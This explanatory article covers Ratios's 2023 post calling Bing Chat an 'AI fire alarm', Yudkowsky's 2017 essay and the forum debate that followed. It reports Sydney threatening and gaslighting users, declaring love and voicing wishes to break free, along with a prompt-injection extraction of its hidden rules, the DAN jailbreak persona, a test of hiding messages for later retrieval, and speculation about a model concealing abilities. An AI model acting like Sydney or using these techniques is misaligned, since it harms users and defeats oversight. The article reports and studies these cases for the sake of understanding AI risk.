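# "Bing Chat Is the AI Fire Alarm": Ratios's 2023 Argument and the Debate over It

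## Bing Chat's first weeks and Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm" essay

In February 2023, a user called Ratios published "Bing Chat Is the AI Fire Alarm" on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Microsoft had just added Bing Chat, a chatbot, to its Bing search engine. Within days of its release, the chatbot had insulted some of its first users, threatened others and told one that it loved him. Ratios argued that people should treat this behaviour as the "fire alarm" for AI risk. The phrase came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Yudkowsky had argued in an October 2017 essay that no such alarm would ever sound.

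### The first conversations

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group on 7 February 2023 and invited everyone else to join a waiting list. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Microsoft (2023) described the model only as a new one from OpenAI, customised for search and more powerful than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. Microsoft also promised safeguards against harmful content.

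Users soon found that the chatbot had an internal code name, Sydney, which it was instructed not to disclose. They began to use the name for the emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in certain conversations.

One of the first of these conversations to spread began on 12 February, when a Reddit user who was not trying to provoke the chatbot asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had opened two months earlier, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet. It correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and added, "You have not been a good user". It finished by asking the user to click a button to admit the error and apologise. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced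 the exchange at length in *Bing* and considered whether it was a hoax. He thought it was not, because it resembled other conversations then surfacing and the account that posted it looked genuine.

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, tested Bing Chat by telling it that he was a developer at OpenAI and asking it to print its instructions. This is a prompt injection, a message written to make a language model disregard its operator's rules. The chatbot produced a long list of rules for "Sydney", which von Hagen posted on Twitter. Willison noted that several people had extracted practically the same document by other methods, which made it less likely that the model had invented the text.

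Five days later von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and it searched the web and found his posts. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, the reply listed his personal details correctly and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". In another reply, which Willison quotes, the chatbot wrote "My rules are more important than not harming you" and "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities. The question partly explains the wording, since von Hagen had asked outright whether protecting its rules or not harming him mattered more. He told TIME that he did not feel in danger, because the chatbot could do so little, but that he was scared about the long term.

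The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. The Irish Times also ran his column about it, as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that holds what a person represses, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It answered that if it had one, its shadow self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed further, it listed things such a self might do, including engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, before a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour it gave its name as Sydney and wrote that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married,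 and the chatbot insisted that he was not. He changed the subject to buying a garden rake, and the chatbot gave him sensible advice but later returned to the subject of love.

Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that most people would never use it that way, and that it was not sentient. But he wrote that its declaration of love came out of nowhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #1*, found more of a lead-up in the published transcript, where Roose had assured the chatbot that he was its friend and asked it for a secret it had never told anyone. That exchange explains a confession of some kind, but it explains less well why the chatbot then kept insisting for an hour.

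Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gathered these cases and others in a LessWrong post in mid-February. He could not be certain that all of them were real, so he included only cases with screenshots, and he thought their shared features, such as heavy repetition, would be hard for a person to fake. Hubinger called the chatbot misaligned, meaning that it did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. He was surprised at how poor its fine-tuning looked. Fine-tuning is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text in bulk. Several failures seemed new, or worse than anything ChatGPT had shown. The collection shows the worst cases, and some of the users in it had behaved badly too. Mowshowitz points out that one user was lying to the chatbot and being hostile to it.

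### Microsoft's response

Microsoft gave its first public account in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, published on 15 February, before Roose's column appeared. The company reported that it was testing the service with people in more than 169 countries and that 71% had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. It discussed live sports scores, figures from financial reports and requests for new features, and gave a few sentences to the hostile conversations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Microsoft wrote, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or did not fit its "designed tone". The company explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the questioner's tone. It added that most users would not run into this because it took a lot of prompting.

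That explanation fits the Roose conversation well but the *Avatar* exchange poorly, where the user stayed fairly polite and the chatbot turned hostile first. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Roose a similar account in an interview. He called the conversation part of the learning process, said nobody could have discovered such things in the laboratory, and admitted he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He also said Microsoft might try limiting conversation length.

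It did so two days later, on Friday 17 February. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the earlier conversation was cleared and the user had to start again. Microsoft said the great majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. The cap made a two-hour conversation like Roose's impossible but did not change the underlying model.

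Many users disliked the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it the following Tuesday. It first raised the limit slightly, to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it intended to bring longer chats back, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. After further increases through the spring, users could have 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

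### What came out later

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February that the Sydney chatbot had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The behaviour had surprised his team.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India had already complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot named Sydney. Fortune (2023) found the thread, where the chatbot told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), quotes another passage in which the chatbot says it is perfect and does not need the user's feedback. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those from February 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems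 with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, adds that a second user on the forum wanted Microsoft to fix or remove the bot, and that the customer service representative did not seem to understand the complaint. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Microsoft confirmed that it began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Parakhin said that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron and the February 2023 version on the best model OpenAI had produced. So even a year without complaints would have been weak evidence about how the new chatbot would behave. The forum thread is more informative because it shows that reports of the same kind of behaviour had reached Microsoft, at least at its help desk, more than two months before the launch.

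In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against putting the still unreleased GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. OpenAI had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to Engadget's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft's leaders have described the preparations differently. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms before release. Both accounts can be true, since a company can test a product at length and still release it sooner than its supplier advises.

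Why the model behaved as it did is a separate question, and the people who argued over Ratios's post disagreed about it.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2017

Yudkowsky wrote his essay more than five years before these events, in response to researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too distant for anyone to do useful work yet on making it safe. AGI is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky took these researchers to be proposing, in effect, that everyone wait to start until some future event made it clear that AGI was close, and he argued that no event would do so.

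Yudkowsky begins his essay with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room and let smoke seep in. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned reacted only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is worried but doesn't want to look panicky, so they all try to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and because everyone sees calm faces, nobody acts.

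Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm ends this hesitation by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without risking looking foolish. He does not think the alarm works by supplying evidence of a fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire, and he considers an alarm weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door. If people hesitated at the smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more at the alarm, but they get up and leave. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense is therefore a signal that makes it socially safe to act on a danger, whether or not it is good evidence of the danger.

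Yudkowsky's case against AI having a fire alarm starts with experts who misjudged breakthroughs that were close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concludes that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the answer is decades away or very near, not that a forecast of fifty years means two. Wright and Fermi were also leaders in their fields, while almost everybody forecasting a breakthrough has only average knowledge of the field, and the breakthrough arrives when the best-informed project is ready.

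Yudkowsky also argued that AI researchers misjudge how far away AGI is because they estimate from how hard their work feels today. He had asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole research community could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student can now do in a week. The most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is currently difficult, so their work will always feel hard, and they can't count on that feeling going away as a signal that AGI is near.

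Yudkowsky also doubted that many of the forecasts came from any model of progress. At a conference, he heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was very far off, and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively offered two answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this did not refute the prediction. He cared more about the silence, because he thought anyone who could say what AI would be unable to do in ten years should have been ready to say what it would be unable to do in two.

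Yudkowsky took another example from a survey published in 2017 by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach certain milestones. Researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

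Yudkowsky allows that there may be plenty of warning signs, but he expects people always to be able to dispute them, partly because each achievement seems less significant once somebody has achieved it. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He thinks people are often right to discount achievements this way, because nobody knows in advance which tasks have an easy shortcut, and the impressive tasks that AI masters first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, looked to him like the product of more general methods, but he couldn't disprove the reply that Go too had turned out easier than expected.

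He then goes through the signs that leading researchers had said would convince them AGI was near: seeing how to build it with the tools they had, finding that their own work no longer felt hard, or talking with an AI that impressed them as intelligent. He expects all of these to come too late to be useful, and treats the last as more or less the arrival of AGI itself.

Yudkowsky predicts that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI". Until then, he expects no sign that everyone recognises and agrees on, and that would let people act without worrying that it is too early. He does not say that AGI is near, and he allows that opinion may shift. Very late on, it might become respectable to suggest that AGI is ten or fifteen years away, though eminent scientists would still object. If the public does panic, he expects it to do so on terrible reasoning, over relatively trivial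 dangers, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and at a time that matches the real approach of AGI only by coincidence.

Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would respond well even to a clear sign. He bases this on what he calls the law of continued failure, which he illustrates with a country that protects all its bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. He argues that such a country will not fix the system after a hundred million of the numbers leak, because a country able to react sensibly to the leak would not have set up the system in the first place. By the same reasoning, most people who would respond competently to an uncertain sign that AGI was five years away have already thought about it and begun to act.

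Yudkowsky had seen similar delays on a small scale among MIRI's donors. Those who gave one year tended to give the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He suggested that readers who felt too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth, themselves included, put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50% and agreed that a certain response was right. If that felt very different from holding the same estimate alone, he argued, their hesitation had little to do with when AGI would arrive. He advised anyone who still meant to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours every six months drawing up the best plan they could, and to publish it, however bad it was.

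## Ratios's argument and the objections in the comments

Ratios published *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* on 17 February 2023, at 6:51 in the morning UTC according to the list of links under Hubinger's post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Ratios labelled the piece "mostly speculative". It is short, and it never discusses what Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm or why Bing Chat should count as one. Ratios lists some worrying facts and conjectures about the chatbot and leaves the title to state the conclusion. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

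1. Bing Chat is very intelligent, and clearly more so than ChatGPT.
2. It probably runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.
3. Nobody at Microsoft designed its character, which emerged from the model.
4. A naive and emotional character would be a good front for a skilled manipulator, because people drop their guard with anything that resembles a child.
5. Microsoft can restrain the chatbot only by cutting conversations short, so it cannot align even this system.
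6. Much more capable models will follow soon.

Ratios concludes that it is time for somebody to panic in public. The argument does not depend on the conjecture about manipulation, which is its weakest part. If a company releases the most capable chatbot yet, finds that it threatens people, and can do no better than end the conversation, that is worrying whether or not the chatbot is hiding anything.

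### Why Ratios volunteered to panic

Ratios admitted that shouting "Wolf" while everyone else is calm risks a person's status, but claimed to have no status to lose and hoped that going first might set off a "respectability cascade".

The idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who mentions in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* that he wrote about it in 2019. The opening of that post, which accompanies a 7 February 2019 reading on Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* page, uses gay rights as its example. In the history Alexander had heard, which he calls heavily mythicised, respectable societies quietly lobbied elites and achieved little. Then outsiders with nothing to lose came out in public. Most people disliked them, but people who were perhaps 10% of the way to being respectable now felt able to join in, then people who were 20% of the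 way there, and eventually members of Congress. In a May 2021 passage preserved in an archive entry on the *respectability cascade*, he adds that the view must already be fairly common, though not one respectable people can voice. Everyone attacks the first speakers, and the next ones take courage from seeing them survive.

A cascade ends pluralistic ignorance more slowly than a fire alarm does, because each person has to see somebody slightly less respectable go first, while an alarm frees everyone to act at the same time.

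It can also work in reverse, as Alexander's 2019 post shows. A professor had taught him that hormone-like pollutants were changing the sexual development of frogs, then a respectable environmental worry. When he mentioned it about a decade later, he found that it was no longer respectable, because the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones had made it one of his themes. Someone without status who shouts about AI may therefore make the subject more embarrassing for the people whose support would matter most.

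The comments were a poor test of which would happen, because people on the forum had worried openly about AI for years and commenters risked little by speaking. One of the first comments came from "another weirdo" who thanked Ratios for writing what they had not wanted to work up the rigour to post themselves. Another commenter objected that what is respectable to one audience may not be to another, and that truthfulness, not status, mattered here.

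### How capable was it?

Ratios's main evidence for Bing Chat's intelligence was a Reddit puzzle about whether Bob, who is married to Sandra, loves dogs. Ratios thought that most children would fail it, and that answering it took a complex model of the world because nothing very similar could be in the training data. Ratios thought Bing Chat's answer was much better than ChatGPT's, but the commenters could not settle on the right answer. One asked whether it was that Bob was just trying to make Sandra happy. Another sided with ChatGPT but noted that nobody knew how Bob had said "Great!". Ratios also pointed to fiction the chatbot had written for Ethan Mollick, a business professor, and found the writing far better than ChatGPT's. These examples support the claim that Bing Chat was better than ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence for Ratios's further claim that it already had human-level intelligence.

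One commenter denied that Bing Chat was intelligent or really had a character. Another replied that this was moving the goalposts, because practically any layperson, and any researcher before 2015, would have called such a system intelligent. The sceptic had gone back and forth, but held that a system unable to notice blatant inconsistencies was no more intelligent than a parrot. A third commenter suggested that people impressed by Bing Chat were counting the hard tasks it managed in many different areas, while those unimpressed were counting its mistakes. This commenter thought the successes were stronger evidence that AGI was near than the mistakes were that it was far off.

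That seems the right way to weigh them when assessing risk. A system that argues about what year it is can still be dangerous if it is very good at something else, and developers can often remove a mistake in the next version. The sceptic still welcomed the alarm, because people who wrongly believed that Bing Chat was intelligent would be more inclined to support regulation and careful deployment, both of which the sceptic favoured.

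Ratios correctly guessed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. The evidence was circumstantial: the quality of the answers, a rumour that GPT-4 would come out early in 2023, and the money at stake. Microsoft was going after Google's search business, which Ratios valued at $1.25 trillion, and had a strong incentive to use the best model it could get. One commenter noted that the chatbot claimed to use "GPT 4.0 technology". Another called this minimal evidence, because the model had just retrieved about ten search results, any of which might have repeated the speculation. Microsoft confirmed the guess in March, on the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. According to GeekWire, Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4.

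The confirmation helps Ratios's argument less than it might seem to. Ratios was struck that Sydney came only a few months after ChatGPT, and measured AI's pace by the difference between them. But ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and other models in that series had been nearly as good for some time. A commenter who was already fairly sure that Sydney was GPT-4 pointed out that the supposedly sudden jump had taken an entire GPT generation.

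### Whether anyone should have been surprised

The same commenter, Ratios's most persistent critic, found the general reaction to Bing Chat confusing. The critic said the chatbot's abilities were about what one would expect of GPT-4, or even a little less, and that users could already get GPT-3 to play characters just as nasty. In the critic's view, Microsoft was careless to release the chatbot in that state and stupid to connect it to the internet, but anyone who had seen how easily users broke ChatGPT's rules should have expected carelessness. The critic argued that people whose forecasts already included something weird and scary at about this point should not become more worried when it arrived.

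One commenter replied that progress that stays on trend is also evidence. AI companies had been improving language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, and nobody could be certain that this would keep working. Bing Chat could have fallen below the trend but did not, so the commenter argued that anyone who had been unsure the trend would continue should now expect AGI somewhat sooner.

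The reply is correct as a matter of probability, but how much the evidence should change a person's estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that scaling will work all the way to AGI, which would require it to work for GPT-4 too. If they were already 95% sure that GPT-4 would be on trend, its success raises the 30% to about 32% (0.30 divided by 0.95). If they had given GPT-4 only a 60% chance, its success raises the 30% to 50%. The critic was in the first group and called the evidence real but "borderline trivial". They had always expected the trend to last this long and had doubts only about GPT-5 and beyond, where data might run short or the returns might stop justifying the cost.

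By contrast, a self-described layman in the same thread had put the big changes at around 2050, "mainly based upon utter whimsy", then moved them to the current decade after using ChatGPT and to the next five years because of Sydney. In the end, Ratios and the critic came close to agreeing. Ratios allowed that people who already expected the worst had no reason to change their minds. The critic conceded that the opening comment had been too strong and that newcomers could reasonably update. The critic's frustration was mainly with people who had followed these models for years and were acting as if they had learned something new.

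### A character without an author

The two disagreed much more about where Sydney came from. Ratios quoted Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who had described Sydney as a "high-strung yandere" with borderline personality disorder and a sense of self. A yandere is a stock character in Japanese fiction whose love turns obsessive and violent. Janus explained in the comments that the tone was humorous and that the description came from great respect. Some people suspected that Microsoft had built the character for publicity. Ratios rejected this because Microsoft needed trust rather than publicity, and suspected that the model was acting like a child on purpose, writing that "Bing reads like a genius that tries to act like an emotional little girl".

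The critic answered with the simulator view, according to which a language model produces characters without having their aims. A model trained on enormous amounts of text can continue a scene with a liar, a saint or a jealous lover, depending on the prompt and any later training. On this view, Sydney was a character that poor fine-tuning had produced by accident. Microsoft had not chosen it, but that did not mean the model had. The critic added that if the model really had picked this character to manipulate people, that would be a reason to think it less intelligent.

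Ratios replied with a case from Hubinger's collection. A user had cut the mention of Bing Chat from a tweet about it, then asked the chatbot to translate the rest into Ukrainian. The chatbot searched for the text without being asked, found out what it referred to, and refused to translate it because it was offensive. Ratios had not expected that much agency from a language model.

The critic thought that the search might just be how Bing worked, since the software seemed to look up part of most prompts. Ratios objected that the conversation log showed when a search took place, and it did not happen every time. The critic also said that the original GPT-3 models gave similar refusals when given a prompt like Sydney's, which apparently included instructions to resist manipulation. The critic's best evidence was that users could still talk Bing Chat into playing other characters, such as DAN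 ("Do Anything Now"), a popular persona for getting chatbots to ignore their rules. These characters made far less effort to be liked. If the model itself had been pursuing likeability, it should have done so whatever character it was playing.

Ratios fell back on Sydney's style, arguing that it piled up short, repetitive sentences in a way that no human writer did and that Ratios had never seen from GPT-3. Ratios suggested that the model might be trying to manipulate people but not yet be clever enough to do it well, or that it might be hiding some of its abilities. Ratios added a smiley to the second suggestion, which no behaviour could count against. The critic attributed the style to GPT's long-standing tendency to repeat itself, combined with hasty fine-tuning, and admitted to having no decisive evidence either way.

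Another commenter had meanwhile run a small test relevant to the idea that Bing Chat was a hidden genius. Bing Chat kept no memory between conversations, but in theory it could hide messages in text that people would copy onto the web, then find them there later. The commenter asked it to conceal the word "potato" in an explanation of how aeroplanes fly. It wrote five sentences and said that their first letters spelled "potato" backwards. One sentence began with A and the other four with T. When the commenter went through the letters, the chatbot insisted that "The" started with O. This failure does not rule out deception, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bing Chat was a master manipulator. The commenter later found that GPT-4 did much better on OpenAI's own website.

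The most useful explanation of Sydney came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Ratios had cited on the GPT-4 question. Gwern proposed that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned a GPT-4 model on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that rewards a model for answers people prefer. OpenAI had used RLHF to make ChatGPT polite. Without it, a model that has only learned to continue dialogues will continue hostile ones too. Karnofsky (2023), in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, gave much the same account as his best guess and thought the problem might be straightforward to fix. Microsoft's announcement in March confirmed that the model was GPT-4 but did not describe how it was trained. OpenAI had reportedly warned that the model needed more training, which is consistent with Gwern's account but doesn't prove it.

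If Gwern was right, then Ratios was right that nobody had designed the character, but the cap on conversation length was much weaker evidence than it looked. Microsoft had not tried the usual remedy and seen it fail. It had apparently skipped it, and then used the one fix that it could apply within a day. (Microsoft announced the cap several hours after the time on Ratios's post, so Ratios either added the sentence about it later or was describing some earlier limit.)

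Later experiments have made it more plausible that a model could acquire a character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. Narrow training can evidently change a model's behaviour broadly in ways nobody intended, even if no schemer inside the model chooses the change. That supports the critic's account of Sydney, but it is also a reason to worry about fine-tuning.

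### Can a next-word predictor want anything?

A newcomer to the forum with a light background in machine learning thought the whole discussion rested on a mistake. They argued that a language model only predicts the next word, so no version of ChatGPT could ever be an agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve goals. They were 99% sure of this and suspected that Ratios did not understand what a language model was.

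One reply distinguished a system's output from the process that produces it. A person locked in a room who could only read text and give probabilities for the next word would be a next-word predictor, but would still have thoughts and aims. A simple lookup table could do the same job badly. We therefore can't infer what kind of process a system uses from the fact that it predicts words. The newcomer accepted the logic but thought that the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that a real language model was like the person in the room. That objection is fair up to a point, since the thought experiment shows only that such a model is possible.

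Other commenters thought it did not matter what was inside the model. Anyone could ask a passive model what an agent would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat, and a short script could run this loop without a person. The commenter who described the loop thought Bing Chat was too weak to be dangerous in this way, but later added a note pointing to Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, two programs that worked roughly as described. This was the most successful prediction in the thread, and companies now sell agents that work on much the same principle. The newcomer remained sceptical but found the replies more convincing than the post, because Ratios's examples mostly showed a strange personality rather than a dangerous ability.

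Two participants then argued at length about mesa-optimisers, systems with aims of their own that could arise inside a network during training. One, who called them "demons", thought that none had yet appeared and that current language models were unlikely to produce one. The other thought simple examples already existed.

### Careless companies

Another group of commenters agreed that the episode was bad but thought it was evidence about Microsoft and OpenAI rather than AI. One wrote that it probably revealed nothing new about how hard it would be to align future models. This commenter thought the most likely causes were a lack of meaningful testing and a poor safety culture, and said OpenAI owed the public a clear account of its role. The commenter hoped that most of the mistakes were Microsoft's, since OpenAI would be training the next models.

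If Gwern's explanation is correct, this is largely right about the technical problem, because a product that skipped a standard safety step provides little evidence about how well that step works. But Ratios was worried about what would happen in the world, which depends as much on how companies behave as on how difficult the research is.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a position between the two sides on 28 February. He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles. Asked whether its behaviour showed the first signs of the risks he had been writing about, he answered "yes and no". He thought the chatbot posed no threat of global catastrophe and was more likely to be acting out a kind of story it had seen before than to have developed goals of its own, though he noted that acting out a story could be dangerous too. But he was disturbed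 that no outsider could say why it behaved as it did. In his view, companies were building ever larger systems with very little idea of what went on inside them, and competition could push them to rush even very powerful ones to customers.

Karnofsky also expected Bing Chat to become less weird, and warned that this might give false reassurance. A commenter on Ratios's post had similarly argued that a model with obvious flaws may be less dangerous than a polished one, because people can see what is wrong with it. On this view, the message cap and any later retraining would remove the behavior that had alarmed people without showing that the underlying problem was any smaller.

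### How soon

Ratios's boldest forecast came in the comments. Ratios argued that capability had leapt in a few months while alignment had got worse, and that "extrapolating even a year forward" seemed to put the world on the verge of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The critic did not expect superintelligence within a year. When Ratios asked for numbers, the critic gave a 10% chance of AGI within two to three years, 50% within ten to fifteen, and 90% by 2050, all with wide uncertainty.

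The year ended in February 2024, and superintelligence was not close. By December 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fail at a good deal of ordinary professional work. The critic's two to three years ended in February 2026 without AGI in the usual sense, as one would expect from a 10% forecast. But the critic would count a language model as AGI once it could play a deceptive character that planned far ahead and did something dangerous entirely on its own, such as copying the model to a private server or acquiring resources online. Current agents are much closer to that than Bing Chat, which could only search and talk. The critic's date for a 50% chance of AGI falls between 2033 and 2038.

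## Whether any event can be a fire alarm

In *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, Ratios volunteered to panic because everyone else was calm. But a fire alarm, as Yudkowsky describes it, lets people react without having to be brave, so the title is hard to accept in his sense of the term. If Bing Chat had been such an alarm, Ratios would not have risked status by panicking or needed to hope that others would follow.

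The post therefore comes closer to illustrating the 2017 essay than to refuting it, since one person pointed to a sign of danger and others began to argue about whether it was one. On a more generous reading of the title, Ratios may have meant that Bing Chat was bad enough to justify setting off an alarm by hand, as people can in many buildings. Yudkowsky never denied that people could raise an alarm, and he wanted them to act without waiting for one. The claim could even have made itself true, because an alarm only has to let everyone know that it is acceptable to worry, and they would have known that if enough people had agreed that Bing Chat was the alarm.

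Ratios's most persistent critic thought that calling a fire alarm for "memetic purposes", meaning to spread the message, would require an event that showed outsiders why AI might threaten human survival. The critic didn't think Bing Chat showed this clearly enough.

Another commenter answered that the alarm had been going off for years and that Bing Chat was when "a whole bunch of people finally heard it". One commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* described such a reaction, writing that the Bing episode had pushed them to look deeper into AI safety, though they thought they would have got there eventually. The critic thought that Bing Chat had mainly added a malicious character to what ChatGPT had already shown, and that people frightened by this character might demand the wrong fix or worry about the wrong problem.

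An alarm that people hear one at a time over several years can't create common knowledge, because nobody who hears it can tell who else has. The commenter was describing evidence that builds up until more people notice it, which is closer to smoke than to an alarm. Still, the commenter's account of how people come to worry about something may be more accurate than Yudkowsky's.

### Grace on how fire alarms work

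Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, made a similar case before Bing Chat existed. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but argues that even literal fire alarms seldom work as he describes. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and quite a few seemed to assume that somebody would come for them if it mattered. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She is unsure how far social pressure explains the deaths. These few films and anecdotes show that an alarm doesn't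 reliably get a group to act, though they can't show how often alarms fail.

Grace also argues that an alarm can't make it common knowledge that leaving is fine if people know that others sometimes ignore alarms. She suspects that alarms get people out of buildings mostly by waking those who are asleep, by being unbearably loud and, in schools and dormitories, by signalling that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement, and Grace thinks evidence about AI can gradually do the same. It is easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary.

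Grace also points out that people build fire alarms in advance, deciding how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should do when they sound. Developments in AI come with no such instructions. She suggests, not very seriously, an alarm system that would sound in every building when GPT-7 arrived and stop only when the authorities had checked that it was safe. An event might work as a fire alarm if institutions had agreed beforehand how to respond to it, but in Bing Chat's case nobody had agreed on anything that a threatening chatbot should trigger.

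In Grace's own model, concern builds through conversation. One person asks whether anybody else smells something, another thinks they do, and a third goes to look. Those who speak first risk embarrassment but make it easier for the next person. Her example is recombinant DNA. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and their concern spread until it led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed them to the end. The campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer also began with small groups who were already investigating. Grace knows of no moment in either case when everyone suddenly agreed.

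Ratios's post fits this model well. Ratios had little to lose, spoke early, pointed to evidence that others could check, and prompted at least one person who had been worrying in private to speak up. Grace doubts that people need a fire alarm, so it wouldn't matter much to her that Bing Chat was not one.

But she doesn't assume that calm groups are wrong. A group has more information than one person, and the groups in the smoke experiment were correct that there was no fire. The calmer commenters on Ratios's post had reasons for their calm and were not hiding worry the way people do in pluralistic ignorance.

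Grace also describes how concern dies down. People often present a worry as a joke to avoid looking scared, and if others joke back, the worried people relax. She was once in a city square with colleagues when there was an extremely loud bang nearby. They joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly looked it up on her phone. Concern about Sydney died down in a similar way.

### Sydney as a warning shot

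"Warning shot" describes Bing Chat better than "fire alarm" does. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, on AISafety.info, describes a fire alarm as a sign that AI has become very capable, while a warning shot usually involves an AI that misbehaves or causes damage. Bing Chat became famous for its threats, though Ratios was also worried about its abilities. The site's example of a possible fire alarm is an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard, but there was no such agreement, and it is still unclear how close AGI is.

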